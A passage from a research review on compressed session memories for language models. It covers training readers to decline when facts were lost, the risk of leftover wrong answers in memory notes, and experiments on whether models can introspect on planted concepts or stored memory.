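*Compression-Aware Abstention* (Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on facts that were present and then lost. They use KVzip, which keeps some of a text's cache entries and discards the others, so their memory contains no learned vectors. In their main tests, they delete tokens from the text according to KVzip's choices and give the model the remaining tokens as an ordinary prompt.

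This makes it possible to check whether the evidence survived. For each question, the researchers locate the short phrases needed for the answer, typically about three tokens long, and calculate the share of each phrase $S_k$ that remains:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\text{surviving tokens of } S_k}{\text{all tokens of } S_k}$$

The model should answer if at least 80% of every phrase survives, and give a fixed refusal if less than 30% of any phrase survives. The researchers leave out the cases in between. In one example, the question was who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The founder's name, Mike Medavoy, was missing from the text, and the unmodified model answered "Kevin Smith".

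Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari trained a small adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on about 2,600 such examples. On the test questions whose evidence was gone, confident wrong answers fell from 232 to 7. The share of all test questions that the model either answered correctly or justifiably refused to answer rose from 32% to 86%.

Those totals are less impressive than they look because evidence was missing for 366 of the 463 questions, so a model that always refused would score 79%. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari found that a rule based only on how much of the text remained could score 93%. They therefore looked separately at texts cut to half their length, where about half the questions were answerable and such a rule scored only 54%. An adapter trained on deletions from three compression methods scored 69% on these texts, compared with 44% for the unmodified model.

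Another test kept the length constant. For 22 answerable questions, the researchers gave the model either the half of the text that KVzip ranked as most important or the other half. The adapter answered from the important half but refused all 22 questions when given the other half, so it was responding to the content and not just the length.

The adapter still failed on cases that matter a lot for session memories, in which 80% of the text remained but the needed phrase was gone. There were only seven such cases, and in all three training runs the adapter trained on KVzip's deletions alone gave confident wrong answers to the same four. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari conclude that it had learned to use strong cues, such as how much was missing, better than it had learned to check for the particular fact. The same problem would arise with a memory that keeps nearly the whole session but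 loses the door code.

### From deleted text to a compressed cache

The researchers also tested the adapter on a real compressed cache, where the model reads the whole text before the system discards some entries. This is closer to a latent memory, although the remaining entries are still the model's own and not learned replacements. On the 97 questions whose evidence was labeled as surviving, the unmodified model answered only 4 correctly. After training on compressed caches, it answered 24 correctly.

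The model behaved correctly on 82% of all the questions, but always refusing would again have scored 79%. On caches that kept 80% of their entries, the trained model answered 22 of the 69 answerable questions (32%) correctly and 30% incorrectly. It presumably declined most of the rest. The model had learned much more about refusing than about reading the damaged cache.

The labels are also less certain here, because deleting the entries for the founder's name doesn't guarantee that the name is gone. The model computed later entries while the name was still visible, so those entries may carry some information about it.

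Soft tokens would make the task even harder. Text with deleted words has broken phrases, and the adapter seems to depend partly on familiar patterns of damage. On 89 examples, an adapter trained only with KVzip refused correctly under KVzip but hallucinated under another method, SnapKV. Training on several methods fixed 82 of them. Soft tokens have the same length and form whether or not they preserved the door code, so there may be no visible damage to learn from.

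### A leftover answer can be worse than an empty memory

A partial record can make a model more willing to answer than no record at all. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with short text notes. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at \$4 each and 9 pens at \$2 each. A false remark gives the cost of the pens as \$27, and the model calculates a total of \$55. A new session then receives only a note from the first session and a statement that the cost of the pens was wrong.

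Under strong compression, the "lossy" note keeps the \$55 and drops the prices and quantities. The model can't calculate the right total of \$46 from it, so it should decline. Kwon compared this note with an empty one in 96 trials per condition. In another version, the model had to enter a number in a required field and couldn't decline. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Model | Wrong answer, empty note | Wrong answer, lossy note | Old total repeated, lossy note and required field |
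|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 17 | 49 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 57 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

Two more models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, also gave more wrong answers with the lossy note than with the empty one, by 83 and 39 percentage points. The other four of the eight models declined with either note when they were allowed to. They included the small GPT-4o mini, so the ability to decline doesn't depend only on size. When these four had to enter a number with the lossy note, they repeated the old total in 72% to 100% of trials. No model gave that total when it had to enter a number with an empty note.

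Kwon acknowledges that declining is easy when the note is empty, because the model has nothing to calculate from. The informative result is that one leftover number changed the behaviour of half the models. The required field matters for memory systems too, since models often have to fill in forms for other software. If a form requires a door code and has no way to mark it as unknown, an assistant can't report that the code is missing, even if it detects that.

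The model could read the whole note here, so it could detect that the note contained no prices. A model reading soft tokens that finds a blurred "48" followed by something uncertain can't check for missing information in this way. The Cartridges result hints at a similar effect, because there too the model answered with a loaded memory and refused with an empty one. But the causes may differ, since Kwon's note held a wrong answer to the question, while the Cartridges held nothing relevant to it.

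### Training a reader to decline

Any method that increases refusals risks making the model decline questions it could have answered. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari measured this on the texts that kept 80% of their tokens. When they told the unmodified model to refuse if the evidence was insufficient, it declined about half of the answerable questions. The adapter trained on several compression methods declined only 6% to 10%, and it answered at least as many of the answerable questions correctly as the unmodified model did. When the memory is ordinary text, training can teach a model to refuse without losing many correct answers.

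*Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) applies a similar idea to facts about users that a system stores in an adapter. The paper adds a second adapter and trains it to output "Unknown" when the place for a fact is empty. If the system wrote the fact only weakly, "Unknown" is the target with a probability that falls as the writing gets stronger, for example from 0.9 at a writing depth of 20 to zero at 150. The model may invent values from weak traces if this probability falls too early, or refuse everything if it falls too late.

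The right balance depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong door code does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, a reader should give the code only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. If a wrong name for a dog does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%. The reader therefore needs a separate and fairly accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right about each fact. With only a general tendency towards caution, it would withhold too many dogs' names or give too many wrong codes.

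For learned vectors, it should be easy to produce training data about facts that never came up. Developers could pair questions from one session with the memory of another, check the second session's full text to confirm that it lacks the answer, and train the reader to decline. Mixing in questions that the second session does answer would discourage the reader from refusing everything.

Lost facts are harder to label because nobody can count how many tokens of a door code survive inside a soft token. A wrong answer from the reader doesn't prove that the fact is lost. After retraining, Ting and colleagues' reader recovered many facts it had previously got wrong, using the same vectors. Training the earlier reader to refuse those questions would have taught it to decline answers that its memory held. It would be safer to train the reader to use the vectors as well as it can before teaching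 it to decline.

The system could also test the memory while it still has the original text. It could ask the reader for each important fact, compare the answers with the text, and save a short written list of the failures. Similarly, Kwon found that when a text note could not hold all the line items, the model failed silently unless the note recorded whether it was complete. With a list of failures, an assistant could tell a user that she once gave it a door code but that it no longer has the digits. It would be reading this from the list, though, and would need no insight into the vectors.

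## Is an accurate report a case of introspection or of reading?

Suppose an assistant with no written list to consult tells a user that she once gave it a door code and that it has lost the last two digits. If that is true, the assistant seems to be reporting on its own memory. It is less clear whether it is introspecting, meaning examining its own internal state, or only reading its input carefully.

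### Three conditions

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) call a report introspection if it is accurate, the internal state it describes is one of its causes, and the model has access to that state that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

A grounded report already meets the conditions on accuracy and cause. The access condition excludes inferences that anyone could make. For example, a model might correctly infer from its own strange-looking earlier replies that someone has manipulated it, but a user who read those replies could infer the same thing.

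With a compressed memory, whether a report meets the access condition depends heavily on what evidence the observer gets. If the observer sees only the current conversation, they can't know the door code, so any correct recall of it would pass. Nothing would pass if the observer had a copy of the reader and the same vectors, because they would get exactly the reader's answer. Comparing the reader with a different model doesn't help much either. Some studies found that models explain their own activations better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) attributes this to architecture, because a model already computes in its own format, while another model first has to learn to translate it. Compressed vectors generally work only with one particular reader, so that reader would do better in such a comparison whether or not it could introspect.

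Some researchers require more than these three conditions. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, imagines stimulating a model so that the word "love" becomes very likely. Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about" and completes the sentence with "love". The report is accurate and the state caused it, but before the model produced the word, nothing in it represented the fact that it was thinking about love. Lindsey requires such a representation of the state, though the experiments test for it only indirectly. Singh and colleagues also require it and call it second-order computation.

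### The case for reading

Soft tokens enter the reader model where word vectors normally do. If a prompt contains the sentence "My dog is called Biscuit" and the reader model answers "Biscuit" when asked the dog's name, nobody would call the answer introspection. Replacing the sentence with a soft token changes the format of the input, but the reader model still reports what an outside input conveys.

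Consulting a gist's cache entries is not enough for introspection, even though those keys and values are results of the model's own computation. A model also uses its key-value cache to answer questions about ordinary text, so by that standard every answer about a prompt would be introspective. Singh and colleagues point out that everything a language model does is a computation over hidden states (its internal vectors). A model that labels a film review as positive is reading out a hidden state, and nobody takes this as a sign that it introspects.

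This objection applies to reciting a session, answering questions about it and describing what it contained. It also fits the self-verbalisation results fairly well, since Maher's model described soft tokens best after training had fitted them into a sentence as if they were ordinary words.

### Reports about the memory itself

Unlike "Your code is 4827", which is about a door, other reports describe the state of the memory. Examples are "The last two digits are faint", "you never told me your cat's name" and "I have no earlier session loaded". None of these is stated in the stored session, so the reader would have to detect some property of the vectors, or of its own processing, and put it into words.

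This reply shows that such reports require more than repeating the content, but they may still not need introspection. Someone who says that a line on a smudged photocopy is illegible is describing the page, not their own mind. A reader could similarly learn to say "faint" whenever its probabilities for the next digit are spread out. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an internal vector exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything in their sense of the word.

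Such a rule would serve a user who wants her door code as long as it worked. The distinction matters more when conditions change. Singh and colleagues suggest that a real representation of abnormal processing should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and that the model should also use it for other purposes, such as hedging. A rule tied to one cue fails when the cue is absent, much as Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari's adapter failed when nearly all of a text survived but the needed phrase was missing.

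### Planting a concept

None of the introspection experiments discussed here uses a compressed memory. The closest ones change a model's internal state in a known way and ask the model about the change. To obtain a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations of a Claude model, one of Anthropic's language models, on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for prompts about other words. The test prompt then explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. From just before the question until the end of the answer, Lindsey added the vector $v$ to the model's internal vector $h_\ell$ at one layer $\ell$, with strength $\alpha$:

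$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently claimed to detect something, named the right concept, and made the claim before it mentioned the concept. The order matters because a model that had already written about bread, for example, could infer from its own text that the concept had been injected. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

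Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when concepts were planted at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. With nothing planted, none of the publicly released models claimed a detection in 100 trials. Planted concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer is no. The model might have claimed a detection just so it could mention the word, so Lindsey let it name any concept when it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

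A planted concept can affect a model's wording without the model reporting it. In one failed trial with "ocean" planted, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Similarly, Maher's Spanish soft prompt made the model answer in Spanish without saying that it had been told to.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state and not only on the visible text. But this second answer was wrong, because the model had never chosen the word. The same could happen with a session memory, because a reader that faithfully consults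 the memory's vectors will repeat any false fact they hold.

### A concept left only in the cache

In Lindsey's main test, the planted vector is still acting on the model while it answers. A past session is over by the time anyone asks about it, so the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are a closer parallel. They planted a concept in layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while it processed a fixed opening exchange. They then stopped planting the concept but kept the cache entries from that exchange. In a second message, they asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and they measured the probability that its next word was "yes". The wording of the conversation was the same with and without a planted concept, so any difference in that probability had to come through the cache.

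When the model was asked directly, planting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a short document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's results, planting a concept raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. The table gives three models' accuracy on this direct question, averaged over trials with and without a planted concept, so chance is 50%.

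| Model | No document | Document on AI introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2 | 37.9 |

The document that helped both Qwen models made Llama worse than chance, mostly because Llama then claimed to detect a concept in 97% of trials where none had been planted. Qwen-32B did best, at 84%, when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and padded the prompt with meaningless Latin. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the vague question may be easier because the model can answer it from the concept's ordinary effects, without detecting the interference. Qwen-32B did about as well when the prompt falsely said the researchers had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.

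Planting a concept barely affected questions with obvious answers, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But on four questions that people often get wrong, the probability of "yes" shifted by as much as 25.8 percentage points under some prompts. One of the four was whether the model could remember previous conversations, so an assistant's answer to that question may be a poor guide to whether it has a memory loaded.

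The model's internal vectors also carried a stronger signal than its answers conveyed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the vectors inside a model into word probabilities as if they were its final output. When a concept was present, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% a few layers before the end, then dropped sharply. They cite a possible explanation from Macar and colleagues (2026), who studied the open model Gemma 3 27B. In that model, some internal features produce a "no" by default, and evidence of a planted concept suppresses them. Removing the model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So training may be part of the reason a model denies detecting anything. If the same holds for session memories, a reader could wrongly report that it has nothing stored even though its internal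 vectors register the memory.

### Detecting that something is there and guessing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer for each, Qwen3-235B said it detected a planted concept in 53.9% of its intelligible responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither did so in the few dozen trials without a planted concept. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of responses and Llama in at most 12.9%. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's.

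Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that correct names come from the planted vector itself, which makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. Several results support this. Wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the planted one. They appeared about 12 words into Qwen's response, while correct names came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. And when the researchers first added the planted word to the conversation as the model's own reply, naming improved more than detection. Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, while the largest improvement in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points.

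Another test gives limited evidence that detection and naming are separate. When the planting stopped before Qwen began to answer, the model detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often. However, this drop occurred with concepts planted in layer 50 or later. In layers 20 to 40, which include the layer where detection worked best, stopping early made no significant difference to how often the concept came up, so some information about it must have survived in the cache.

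Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen-32B a numbered, shuffled list of nine concepts and asked which one they had planted. Reading the answer from layer 62 instead of the output, they recovered up to 1.66 of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits of information about the concept. With the direct description of the experiment and the document on introspection, the figure was 1.05 bits. By our calculation from the published rates, the right concept received about 30% of the probability on average in this case, compared with 11% by chance. But "programming" and "truth" together received 75% of the probability whatever the researchers had planted, and the model almost never identified cats or bread. The 99.7% score for "programming" therefore partly reflects a preference for that answer.

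Surprisingly, the model did no better than chance at saying whether a concept was present under the prompt that gave the most information about which concept it was. A model can therefore detect a concept without identifying it, and information about the concept can be present even when the model doesn't detect it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this information may simply persist from the planting, without the model recognising that it was planted. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their evidence can't exclude this.

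An assistant could correctly report that a stored session mentioned a pet and then supply a typical dog's name, as Qwen supplied "apple". A correct report that something is there is weak evidence that the details after it are accurate.

### An unusual state or a planted one?

Even the detections may be less specific than they look. When steered this way, Qwen3-235B also claimed in 29% of responses at one setting that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think the detections are real at the best layers, because the model said "yes" more often when they asked about thoughts injected into the model itself. At many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injected thought.

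Singh and colleagues compared planted concepts with an ordinary written instruction. In their "gaslight" condition, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it, but the researchers don't alter its activations. A model that monitors its internal states for interference should distinguish the two cases, while one that merely reacts to something odd would confuse them. Lindsey's basic result held for both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but both also often reported an injected thought in the gaslight condition. When the researchers offered "a manipulation of the text" as a third possible answer, Llama still performed near chance and chose the injected thought too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

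Singh and colleagues claim only that the test doesn't show that these models can introspect, not that they can't. They expect that training could teach a model to tell the two kinds of interference apart. Training does improve plain detection. Rivera and Africa, whom they cite, reached 95.5% detection with no false alarms in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. But training might work by giving the model one more learned cue, which would again be closer to the smudged photocopy than to introspection.

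A general sensitivity to oddness would be of limited use for session memories. It might detect unfamiliar input, as when Maher's unframed soft prompt activated features for anomalies and noise. But developers train a reader to take compressed vectors as input, so a loaded memory shouldn't register as odd, even if it has lost the door code.

### Comparison with an outside observer

Planting a concept gives the model information that isn't in the text, so it satisfies the access condition by design. Other experiments have to show separately that the condition is met. In one line of work, researchers computed labels from a model's activations and showed that the model could learn to predict them from examples. Singh and colleagues found that small classifiers predicted the labels at least as well when given only the vectors of the input words, before the model had processed them, so the models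 could have succeeded without drawing on their inner states.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used other language models as the observers. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. A model's actual preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ is the difference in the log probabilities it gives them:

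$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Its stated preference, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, comes from asking it which sentence is better English, or whether each one is acceptable. If model $A$ can introspect, its statements should match its own probabilities better than those of another model $B$, even when $B$ is nearly identical:

$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_A) > r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B)$$

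where $r$ is the correlation across sentence pairs. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, and models had no advantage in predicting themselves once the researchers took similarity into account. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, gave the same result. The models answered the grammar questions well, so they had understood them. The closest comparison, between copies of a model that differ only in their random starting point, was possible only for OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Song and colleagues allow that larger commercial models might do better.

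Two papers do offer evidence of introspection. *Looking Inward* (2024) defined introspection as access to facts about oneself that don't follow from one's training data, and found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues reply that the models differed in other ways that could explain the advantage. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark designed to exclude outside inference, frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, roughly what they would do in a given situation. But a model could predict its behaviour by working out internally what it would answer, and that wouldn't let it identify which facts a memory has lost.

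An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues describe as the most carefully controlled positive result, concerns something closer to stored facts. The researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 invented people, using random weights for features of things such as apartments and refrigerators. The weights never appeared in the training text. When asked how much each feature mattered, the model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices, and further training on accurate self-reports raised this to 0.74. Random weights are hard to guess, so the model was reporting something that training had left inside it. However, it had learned from 5,000 example choices, and its answers were approximate.

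### From one planted idea to a stored session

A planted concept is a single idea, such as bread or justice, whereas a stored session contains many separate facts and the relations between them. Identifying one of nine concepts perfectly takes 3.17 bits, while a four-digit door code takes 13.3. A model that could name every planted concept might still be unable to say whose dog is called Biscuit. These experiments also can't show whether a model knows that half of a fact is missing, because the concept is either present or absent.

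Song and colleagues' comparison could be adapted to test that. Researchers could train two writers that differ only in their random starting points and have each compress the same sessions for one reader. The two memories would lose some of the same facts, because compressors tend to drop long arbitrary strings first, but they would probably differ on others. The reader would then report which facts each memory lacks. If it only assumes that long identifiers are missing, its reports will fit both memories equally well. The informative cases are facts that one memory kept and the other lost. If the reader reports those as missing only with the memory that lost them, its reports depend on the particular vectors it was given. This result wouldn't show whether the reader had introspected or had correctly read a degraded memory, but the user would know which facts to supply again.
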